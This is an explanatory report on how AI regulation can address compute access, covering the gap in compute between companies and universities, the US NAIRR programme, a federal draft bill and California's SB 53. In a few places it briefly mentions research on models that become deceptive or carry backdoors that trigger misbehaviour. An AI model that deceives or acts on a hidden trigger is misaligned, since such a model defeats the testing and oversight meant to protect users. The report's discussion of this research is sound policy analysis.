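# Including compute access in AI regulation: universities, public bodies and companies

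## Compute, who has it, and how rules can deal with it

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. Advanced models need a lot of it, and a small number of companies own or rent most of what exists, while universities and public bodies have little. This matters for regulation because outsiders who want to test a company's claims about a model, or study how models fail, may need machines that only companies have. Some governments have built computing clusters for researchers, and some base legal duties on the amount of compute used to develop a model. Some proposals would also require companies to use part of their compute for safety.

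People who work on AI policy disagree over whether regulation should address access to compute. They disagree partly about the facts, including how wide the gap in access is and which researchers it holds back. The evidence on the second question is mixed.

### The units

Most AI computing runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many small calculations at once. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one such calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Laws express the amount of compute used for a model in FLOP. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and research programmes usually grant compute in that unit. Training sets a model's internal values, its parameters, from data. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Training takes a large amount of compute before anyone uses the model, while inference takes little per answer but continues for as long as the model has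 users.

A small example connects the units. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, measured how long academics would need to train well-known models on the hardware they really have. Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, takes 18 days on four A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip with a rated speed of 310 trillion FLOP per second. Eighteen days contain 1,555,200 seconds, so the most that the four chips can do in that time is

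4 × 1,555,200 × 310 × 10^12 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

The same job takes 4 × 18 × 24 = 1,728 GPU-hours. The FLOP figure is a maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For models run with untuned settings, Khandelwal and colleagues found that estimates based on rated speed were too optimistic by a factor of six. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The same four chips would need about 255 years to reach that threshold, even at full speed.

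Training runs that use about the same number of FLOP can also differ widely in GPU-hours. Pythia's developers originally used 64 GPUs for three days, or 4,608 GPU-hours. Khandelwal and colleagues reduced this to 1,728, mainly by keeping the chips busier, and the training still required roughly the same amount of arithmetic. A law that counts FLOP would treat the two runs as about equal, whereas a grant that counts GPU-hours would deduct nearly three times as much for the original run.

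Analysts measure whole fleets of chips in a third unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a later Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts other chips into this unit by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warns that the result does not perfectly reflect how chips perform on real work.

### Which safety research needs a lot of compute

The cost of safety research varies, and training experimental models is at the expensive end. For example, to test whether a training method makes models deceptive, a researcher has to train several models with the method and several without it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 conference papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. Papers on pre-training, the first and longest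 stage of training, reported significantly more GPUs than papers on later training or on inference. No other difference between kinds of research was statistically significant.

Another reason large evaluations are expensive is that a serious test may need many thousands of answers, even though each one is cheap. Anyone who can afford only a hundred runs will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand. The problem is worse with agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, because a single run can last for hours. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* that papers on agents, code models and language modelling reported some of the most powerful hardware in language research, well above that reported in papers on older topics such as syntax.

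Studying the internals of a large model requires enough chips to hold it in memory. The largest parameter counts that developers report have stayed near one trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A one-trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common format. The larger A100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a researcher needs 25 of them just to load the model.

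Plenty of safety work needs only a few chips or none, including theory, test design, analysis of companies' safety documents, experiments on the internals of small models, and light retraining of open models. But a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, so someone has to check it on a large model.

Compute also does not give an organization model access, meaning how much of a model an outsider may use or inspect. Of the 95 notable models that the AI Index lists for 2025, 45 were open to outsiders only through an API, a connection for sending requests and receiving answers, and developers did not release the training code of 80. A university with a thousand chips still cannot inspect a model that it can reach only through an API.

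### Who holds the machines

The phrase "compute divide" comes from Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. In 2012 a neural network running on GPUs unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and the whole field turned to that method. Ahmed and Wahed treated this as a natural experiment, using conferences outside AI, which the change had barely touched, to estimate how AI conferences would have developed without it. Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers per conference each year, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

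This is good evidence that AI research became more concentrated, but weaker evidence that compute was the cause. Ahmed and Wahed inferred the role of compute partly from the vocabulary of the papers, and they report that the same firms also hired professors away from universities and held large private datasets.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at models instead of papers. From 650 notable models, it selected those in the top quarter for training compute in their period. Academic labs made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams from industry alone made around 81%. The AI Index's latest count, which covers notable models of any size, lists 87 from companies in 2025, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two and two from elsewhere. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list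 by hand, so it is not a census, but no plausible correction would close the gap between companies and academia.

Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Total public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind these estimates, puts the public share at about 60% in 2019 and 15% in 2025, with mixed ownership making up the rest. "Public" here covers both governments and universities, so the universities' own share must be smaller. The public share counts only machines that public bodies own, so it leaves out any time they rent on private ones. Companies also publish less about their systems than public owners do, so the true private share may be higher.

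Ownership is concentrated within the private sector too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table compares Epoch's median estimates of the compute five developers used with some university purchases that Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, listed in 2024 among the largest in academia.

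| Holder | Chips | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100-equivalents (range 1,251,000–2,185,000) | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
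| University of Texas at Austin | 600 H100s | announced 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Harvard University | 384 H100s | announced 2023 | Stanford HAI |
| Princeton University | 300 H100s | announced 2024 | Stanford HAI |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the AI Index's figure of 17.1 million for world capacity. Much of the compute they use does not go to research. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for inference for its customers. Even half of OpenAI's fleet is more than a thousand times the size of the Texas purchase. The university figures are older, and some of these universities will have bought more since.

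American universities do not appear to be catching up in computing capacity. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the large machines of about 50 universities with those of national laboratories and industry. They estimated that capacity grows by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at the laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, capacity would grow 2.3-fold at universities and almost 18-fold in industry over five years.

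### What academics can use

Fleet totals are a poor guide to how much compute one researcher can use. The usual source for that is an April 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. Fifty academics from 35 institutions answered, most of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the common range was one to eight. Some waited two or three days for access. At 41% of respondents' institutions, researchers could not combine several machines for one job, which rules out the larger models. 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three or less out of five.

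Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing because renting cost much more than buying. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

The survey's fifty respondents answered a call on social media and academic chat channels, so they are not a representative sample, and those with complaints had more reason to reply. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still quoted the figures of four GPUs and 85% in November 2026, and studies using other methods found similar results. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from three language-research conferences and found that the median hardware, among papers that reported it, rose from 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or about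 four A100s. Chips improved, but large clusters remained rare, and only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number reported nine GPUs or more.

Published papers understate how much compute researchers use. When Hao and colleagues asked first authors directly, 46% reported using more GPUs than their paper had mentioned, often for experiments that were never published. A worse problem is that studies of published papers miss projects that researchers dropped for lack of chips.

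The compute gap between companies and universities looks much smaller when measured by project than by total hardware owned. Besiroglu and colleagues found that in 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU numbers between academic and industrial papers, although industry dominated the very top of the range. A typical company researcher who publishes at conferences apparently does not use vastly more computing power than a typical professor. The enormous difference is in the few projects that train and run the leading models, and companies publish little about those.

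Research spending is also unequal within academia. Allen and Taufer report that at American research universities with large computing departments, the minimum annual research spending among the best-funded tenth rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending near the bottom hardly changed. A policy that treats universities as one disadvantaged group will not account for this gap.

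### The CSET survey

The main evidence against the usual story comes from a survey of AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Micah Musser and colleagues reported the results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper, presents the same data. The survey pool included about 31,000 people in the United States who had either published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences or been identified through LinkedIn as working in industry. In mid-2022, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. Of those who completed it, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

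Respondents did not report compute as their main constraint. For their most significant project, 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to its success, while 52% rated large amounts of compute that highly. If their budget doubled, 52% would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy compute first. They abandoned or turned down projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute, and 43% had never rejected a project because of a lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported using similar GPU-hours for their most demanding project and were similarly worried about the future.

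Other answers in the same survey fit this conclusion less well. In the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had outgrown their access. Respondents who used more compute were also more worried, and the most worried group was academics who already used a great deal of it.

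This conflicts with the other findings less than it first appears to. The CSET survey provides no evidence about who owns the machines. It asked people what limited the work they had chosen to do, and people choose work that they can do. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". GPU-hours also don't reflect the quality of the chip, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge, so an hour on an old desktop card counts the same as an hour on the best chip available. The survey's date matters most, because the most compute-intensive kind of research was still a small minority of the field at the time. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 and of 35% in 2024. CSET said that such research was the exception to its findings.

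Surveys disagree about how much a lack of compute holds back the average researcher. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that most of their respondents would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware, while CSET's respondents generally wanted more colleagues first. Neither survey can settle the question, because Khandelwal and colleagues had only 50 volunteers and CSET heard from fewer than 2% of its pool. Chen and colleagues offer some support for the view that compute is not the main constraint. In their data, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported hardware capability but only 27% to 32% of citations. Ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in citation rank, after controlling for topic, year and other features of a paper.

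These results give weak support for giving chips to AI researchers in general, but they mostly do not weaken the case for safety research on large models. Citations do not measure whether anyone outside a company could check its claims, and the people who do that work are much more like the worried heavy users in CSET's survey than its average respondent.

### What a rule can do about compute

A rule can deal with compute in four ways, and the debate gets muddled when people run them together.

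Lawmakers can set a compute threshold in FLOP, so that a developer whose training run exceeds it takes on duties such as testing or reporting. This is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and outsiders can often estimate it afterwards from the hardware, even though leading companies no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes. A threshold determines which developers have these duties but doesn't give anyone computing power. Because of the compute divide, nearly all developers above a high threshold will be companies.

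A government can also supply public compute, which is capacity it owns, funds or subsidises for researchers and public bodies, as the United States does through its national AI research resource. The rule then has to set who may apply, for what purposes, and who pays to replace the hardware. Replacement is easy to neglect, but a cluster falls behind newer hardware within a few years of purchase. In 2024, by the prices that Khandelwal and colleagues collected, two H100s for $60,000 trained Pythia-1B about as fast as a machine with four A100s for $85,000.

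A third possibility is to put the obligation on companies, which already have the machines. A safety compute minimum would require a developer to spend at least a set share of its compute on safety research. A sharing rule would require it to give outsiders time on its chips or API credits (prepaid use of its models), or to give deeper model access to a third-party auditor (a person or body outside the company that tests its models or checks its claims). A company could fully meet a spending rule without giving any outsider access to its models.

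Finally, a rule can require companies to report their compute and let someone check the report. At present outsiders mostly have to guess. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, in units of electrical power, and Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If outsiders cannot estimate a company's total compute to within a factor of two, they can hardly verify what fraction of it goes to safety, so a rule about that fraction would depend on trusting the company unless a reporting rule came with it. Hao and colleagues found that authors tend to state their hardware more often at conferences that require it, which suggests that reporting requirements can change behaviour, at least in academic publishing. Checking whether such statements are true is harder, and the methods range from reading a company's internal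 records to measuring activity at the chips.

The main argument for including compute access in regulation is independence. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that universities and public-interest researchers need enough compute to test claims and identify risks without depending on the firms they evaluate, and warns that free cloud credits may steer research towards topics that suit the provider. Besiroglu and colleagues add that companies are likely to do too little of some kinds of research, including the scrutiny of large models, and that public compute should go to that research first. CSET, however, warns that compute is not an all-purpose policy tool and that a large public supply might widen existing inequalities, because those who already use the most are best placed to ask for more.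 US data give this some support: from 2014 to 2023, by Allen and Taufer's figures, researchers at the top tier of research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines. The same chips can also be used for any kind of research, so capacity that a government grants for safety may end up being used to make models more capable. A company under a spending rule has an incentive to relabel ordinary product testing as safety. Even if the gap in access is real and harmful, a research budget may be a better remedy than regulation, since a legislature can fund a cluster without placing a duty on anyone.

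## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main US programme of public compute for AI researchers. Researchers apply through one website and receive time on computers that federal agencies already fund, or chip time and API credits that companies donate. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, leads the programme. NAIRR places no duty on any company, so it shows what a government can achieve by supplying compute alone.

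### From a research cloud to an operations center

In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, then directors of Stanford HAI, called for a "national research cloud" to give academics the kind of computing power and data that companies had. Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force. The task force's final report, published in January 2023, recommended a single portal through which researchers could use machines at many institutions. It put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing and other resources and $55 million to $65 million a year to run the system.

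Congress did not provide that money. Instead, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot with existing machines and whatever companies would contribute. The pilot opened in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 partners outside government, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. It was planned as a two-year proof of concept. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, and his administration supported it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

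In September 2025 NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run a permanent version of the resource. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego won and will run the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of the low end of the task force's estimate of running costs. The award pays for organization and support, and the chips have to come from elsewhere. The center will build the national portal, coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources, train users, and move the useful parts of the pilot into the permanent programme.

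Some compute may come from a programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which NSF announced on August 4, 2026 with a budget of $100 million. Each hub will be a partnership of state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists that expands access to compute in its region and trains people to use it. The operations center will coordinate with the hubs. Khandelwal and colleagues collected a 2024 price of about $30,000 per H100. At that price, $100 million would buy roughly 3,300 chips if none of it went to buildings, power, staff or training. The real number will be lower unless the partners add a lot of their own money.

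### How access works

The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) listed universities, non-profits, federal, state, local and tribal agencies, and small companies with federal grants as eligible to apply. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a talk by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), gives the rules for January 2026. A project must involve AI, everyone on it must work through an eligible organization in the United States, and they must make the results openly available. Most of the machines are open to non-citizens. An allocation lasts up to 12 months and includes no research funding, so applicants need another source of money for salaries.

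An applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers assess it. They consider whether the project fits the programme's focus areas, has a feasible method and needs NAIRR in particular, and whether the team has the experience and can start at once. They also check the arithmetic behind the requested amount. A matching committee then assigns the selected projects to particular machines or services, and can change the amount. Applicants hear back within three months, and setting up an account takes another one to three weeks.

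That timetable suits most academic work but is slow for anyone who wants to test a newly released model, which the developer may have replaced by the time the allocation arrives. The pilot has a faster route for start-up projects, with a decision within two weeks, but each project can use only a capped amount of one resource, for up to three months.

Award sizes vary widely, and the 2024 rules set no upper limit on requests. The model applications that Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, showed to applicants give some idea of the scale, although they are requests and the committee can cut them. One that they rated excellent asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of AI chip, to carry out about 200 training runs. Fifty thousand GPU-hours is a little under six chips running day and night for a year.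 It would cover about 29 training runs of Pythia-1B at the 1,728 GPU-hours that Khandelwal and colleagues needed. On A100s at full rated speed it comes to

50,000 × 3,600 × 310 × 10^12 ≈ 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is about 1/180 of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

A grant of 50,000 A100-hours would still be large for most academics. Those hours would cost about $93,000 at the five-year Amazon price that Khandelwal and colleagues quoted, and most of their respondents had no cloud budget. Another example request was for $16,000 of tokens, the pieces of text by which companies charge for model use, to run an application on OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year.

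### Government machines and company donations

The government's part of NAIRR is mostly university supercomputers that NSF had already paid for. The table adds up the GPUs on the machines that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026.

| Chip | Number | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or Grace Hopper (which contains an H100) | 1,360 | Vista 608, DeltaAI 456, Expanse AI 136, Bridges-2 80, Anvil AI 80 |
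| A100 | 904 or more | Delta 400, Jetstream2 360, Anvil 64, Lonestar6 48, PATh at least 32 |
| V100 | 472 | Bridges-2 264, Expanse 208 |
| A40 | 400 | Delta |
| RTX 5000 | 360 | Frontera |

The total is about 3,500 GPUs, more than half of them older than the H100, plus some specialised AI chips from companies such as Intel and Cerebras. Many of these computers also serve other sciences, so NAIRR users get only a share of their time. The supply is growing. In October 2026 Georgia Tech (2026) opened Nexus, an NSF-supported AI supercomputer, to researchers across the country. A much larger NSF facility at UT Austin, with total funding of about $457 million, is due to start operating in the 2027 fiscal year.

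Companies and non-profits contribute cloud computing, use of their models, and software. In January 2026, Microsoft and IBM were among the donors of cloud computing, and Anthropic and OpenAI were among those offering models. Voltage Park, a cloud company, puts its contribution at one million H100 hours, equal to 114 chips running for a year, in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted 266 projects with agency resources and 172 with industry resources at the end of March 2025, with some projects in both groups.

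Donors can also stop giving. Michael and Middelkoop listed the contributions from Nvidia, Amazon and Google's cloud business as "on pause" in September 2025, and all three were still paused in January 2026. A researcher who plans a year of experiments around a donated service risks such a pause, whatever its cause.

A more serious objection is that donated credits make researchers depend on the companies they study. Marciniak's warning about free cloud credits applies here, and the pilot's rules lend it some support. Every resource provider, including the companies, has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants can ask to be hidden from non-government partners, but only if they request government resources alone. Someone who needs OpenAI credits to look for dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's models therefore can't use that protection, although such a project probably needs it most.

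NSF defends the partnership by arguing that it gives researchers much more than the government could alone. Antypas called the model "VERY advantageous" after the first year. The rules also offer some protection, because the matching committee meets after reviewers have selected a project, and the requirement to publish makes it harder for a donor to suppress an unwelcome result. Researchers who study a closed model have to use the company's API anyway. They would still depend on the company if they paid for access, since it can close a customer's account too.

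These are reasonable answers to the fear that a company will block a project, but they do less about researchers who choose a milder topic because they hope for more credits next year. Such choices would leave little trace in the records. The government could remove most of the incentive to make them by buying the credits itself. A hundred grants of $16,000 would cost $1.6 million, less than a quarter of the operations center's yearly budget. Donated cloud computing would cost far more to replace, but it creates less of a conflict of interest, because an evaluator of Anthropic's models who runs experiments on Voltage Park's chips is not relying on the company under study.

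### Demand and the share for safety

According to Antypas, the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. Some requests may still have been under review, but demand was clearly well above what the pilot had granted. Only 80% of the partners' resources were in use at that point, so part of the shortage came from a mismatch between what companies had offered and what researchers wanted. By September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects. Bruch reports about 900 research teams and educators, from all 50 states.

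The number of requests probably understates the need, because the people who lack compute most may not appear in the figures. Applicants must already have funding for the work, and reviewers favour teams with experience at a similar scale. A group that has never had a cluster will struggle to show such experience, although the start-up projects help with this.

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in early 2024, gave "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" priority over other subjects. It listed testing and verifying models, making them easier to interpret, protecting them against attacks, and ensuring that they meet safety guarantees. By May 2024 the programme was inviting projects in a much wider range of fields, according to the University of Rhode Island's notice to staff, *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). The January 2026 list of six focus areas does not include the word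 "safety", though one area covers AI interpretability, security and trust together with AI methods for scientific discovery.

NSF's summary figures do not show what share of awards went to safety or security. Antypas's overview sorts the allocated compute by field of science, and a safety project could fall under several fields. She highlighted four projects. One, at the University of Washington, worked on removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Another, at the University of Utah, tested whether compressed language models stay accurate and robust. The other two dealt with farming and wildfires. We can infer almost nothing about the several hundred remaining projects from four chosen examples. A proper count should be feasible, because the pilot publishes each project's title, abstract and allocation. NSF would need one if Congress ever reserved part of NAIRR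 for safety.

### NAIRR next to a company's fleet

Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute OpenAI used in December 2025, a month before Dahan and colleagues made their list, is 1,743,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 500 times NAIRR's total, even if all 3,500 federal GPUs in the table were as good as an H100 and NAIRR users had them all the time. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate gives a range from about 360 to 625 times. OpenAI used half of its compute for research and training, and that half is still about 250 times NAIRR's total. These ratios compare whole fleets rather than single clusters, because OpenAI's chips are spread over many sites.

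An earlier estimate gives another way to see the difference. In 2024 CSET put the capacity of the pilot's first machines at 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, at a time when Meta planned to own 350,000. Almost 88% of that capacity came from one old supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024. CSET also worked out how much computing the pilot had actually allocated to projects and arrived at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This would have been enough to train GPT-3.5 once, and not enough for GPT-4. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that CSET used. At full speed, which no real fleet reaches, OpenAI's fleet could do the same amount of work in

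3.2 × 10^24 ÷ (1,743,000 × 10^15) ≈ 1,800 seconds,

or half an hour.

By these numbers, NAIRR is too small if the aim is to let academics train models as capable as the companies' best, and no plausible increase in its budget would change that. It is also too small for some safety research, such as training several versions of a frontier model to find out which stage of training made it deceptive.

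Much safety research needs far less compute. A trillion-parameter model needs 25 A100s, and 50,000 GPU-hours would keep them running for 83 days. That is enough for a serious study of the internals of a large open model, and a single NAIRR award could provide it. Even a small programme can matter if it supports research that the private sector may neglect, and CSET gave supporting such research as one purpose of the pilot.

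This reply works best for open models, since more chips do not let outsiders inspect a closed one. It also depends on safety projects getting the compute, and NAIRR now spreads its awards across medicine, agriculture, physics and teaching. A programme this small could make a real difference to independent testing of AI if it concentrated on that work, but NSF designed NAIRR mainly to spread the use of AI in science.

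### Universities that pool their computing

Universities are also building shared capacity outside NAIRR. On October 8, 2026, the White House announced the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium, where SI stands for superintelligence (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium*, 2026). Its 15 founding members come from ten states and include UT Austin, Texas A&M and the universities of Alabama, Kentucky and Tennessee. They plan to build and share large computing systems. *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research* (Albertson, 2026) reports that the members have together already invested about $1 billion in "SI capabilities". It is unclear what that covers, so it can't be taken as the price of a cluster. The University of Arkansas hopes to use the consortium for research on food systems, materials, supply chains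 and health care.

Older arrangements for sharing computing resources continue to grow. Brown University's *Brown joins collaborative computing center to meet growing data demands, expand research* (2026) announced on December 3 that Brown would move its research computing to the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, a data center that several universities share.

Philanthropic grants can now exceed the budgets of some federal programmes. NCSA, the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, is due to receive $334 million for a machine named Garnet from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (NCSA, 2026). That is more than three times the budget of NSF's hubs programme. Garnet should open in mid-2027 with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100. NCSA will own and operate the machine, so the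 donor can't withdraw it the way a company can pause its credits.

Pooling helps universities keep expensive machines busy and share the staff who run them, but it does less for colleges that have nothing to contribute. The southeastern consortium's founders are mostly large state universities, and some of Garnet's capacity is reserved for researchers at Illinois. By Allen and Taufer's figures, research spending is already highly unequal among American universities, so a national programme open to every institution still has a separate purpose.

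### The bills that would put NAIRR in law

NAIRR has so far depended on executive decisions and NSF's general budget. The CREATE AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2023, would establish it in law. House and Senate committees approved the bill in 2024, but neither chamber held a final vote. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. The bill would direct NSF to establish NAIRR, with a committee of federal agencies to oversee it and an outside organization to run it. NSF has now done much of this through the operations center. A law would make NAIRR harder for a later administration to drop, although Congress would still have to fund it each year.

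The CREATE AI Act had not become law by June 2026, when Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That January, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) had mentioned plans to renew the National AI Initiative Act, which created the original task force.

The new draft runs to 269 pages and covers subjects from school curricula to labour statistics. Its NAIRR section would amend the 2021 defence act to formally establish the programme and create a steering subcommittee. It would also let NAIRR accept cash, services and property from companies, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Cash would leave NAIRR more independent than credits would, since it could decide what to buy. A large donor might still expect some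 influence over the programme.

Roll Call reports that the draft would also impose duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Each would have to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

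Each of these developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to check twice a year whether the developer follows the law and whether its measures against risk are adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, would license these auditors and receive their results. The draft would establish the center in statute, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but its authority would end three years after the law took effect.

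Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone has proposed. Bullock's main argument concerns the power to write detailed rules. Illinois already requires audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, who may compete to be the least troublesome. A federal agency could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences. Bullock also finds gaps in the draft. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor, handed over its records and then ignored the auditor's recommendations.

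The biggest dispute is over state laws. The draft would override, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks courts would probably read the phrase to cover more than those laws, and concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposes the draft for the same reason. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supports the effort but considers the audits too aggressive. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks. The NAIRR section has drawn much less opposition, and the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, listed it among the parts it liked.

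The draft puts public compute and the regulation of developers in one bill but connects them only loosely. Nextgov describes a programme of test facilities that would look for security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities in AI systems, with NAIRR taking part alongside the national laboratories, federal agencies and companies. That could link NAIRR's computing more closely to safety testing. Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk, nevertheless leaves the NAIRR section out of the analysis as mostly irrelevant to that subject. In July 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced, and Bullock expected opposition from both parties.

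## CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster

California has already enacted a law that, like the federal draft, combines public compute with safety duties for the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on September 29, 2025. It provides for CalCompute, a computing cluster that the state would own and researchers could use. The safety duties took effect in 2026, but CalCompute still doesn't exist because the legislature made it conditional on money that the state has not provided. In November 2026 a state agency proposed raising the money from AI developers.

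### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute first reached the governor in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a much stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, SB 1047 would have required developers of frontier models to write safety protocols before training began, make sure they could shut a model down, and assess its risks before release, subject to third-party audits. A new state board would have overseen them. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would also have had a consortium plan CalCompute by January 1, 2026, if the state budget funded it.

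Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it applied strict standards according to a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). His veto message also called for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. Neither point concerned CalCompute, but Newsom had to accept or reject the bill as a whole, so his veto blocked the cluster too.

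Wiener's next bill kept CalCompute and dropped most of the strict requirements. In July 2025 the bill's subject line still listed CalCompute first, ahead of foundation models and whistleblowers. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and places most duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

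SB 53 does little to bring in outside testers. A large developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but it doesn't have to hire any. The Assembly committee had proposed mandatory yearly audits starting in 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out.

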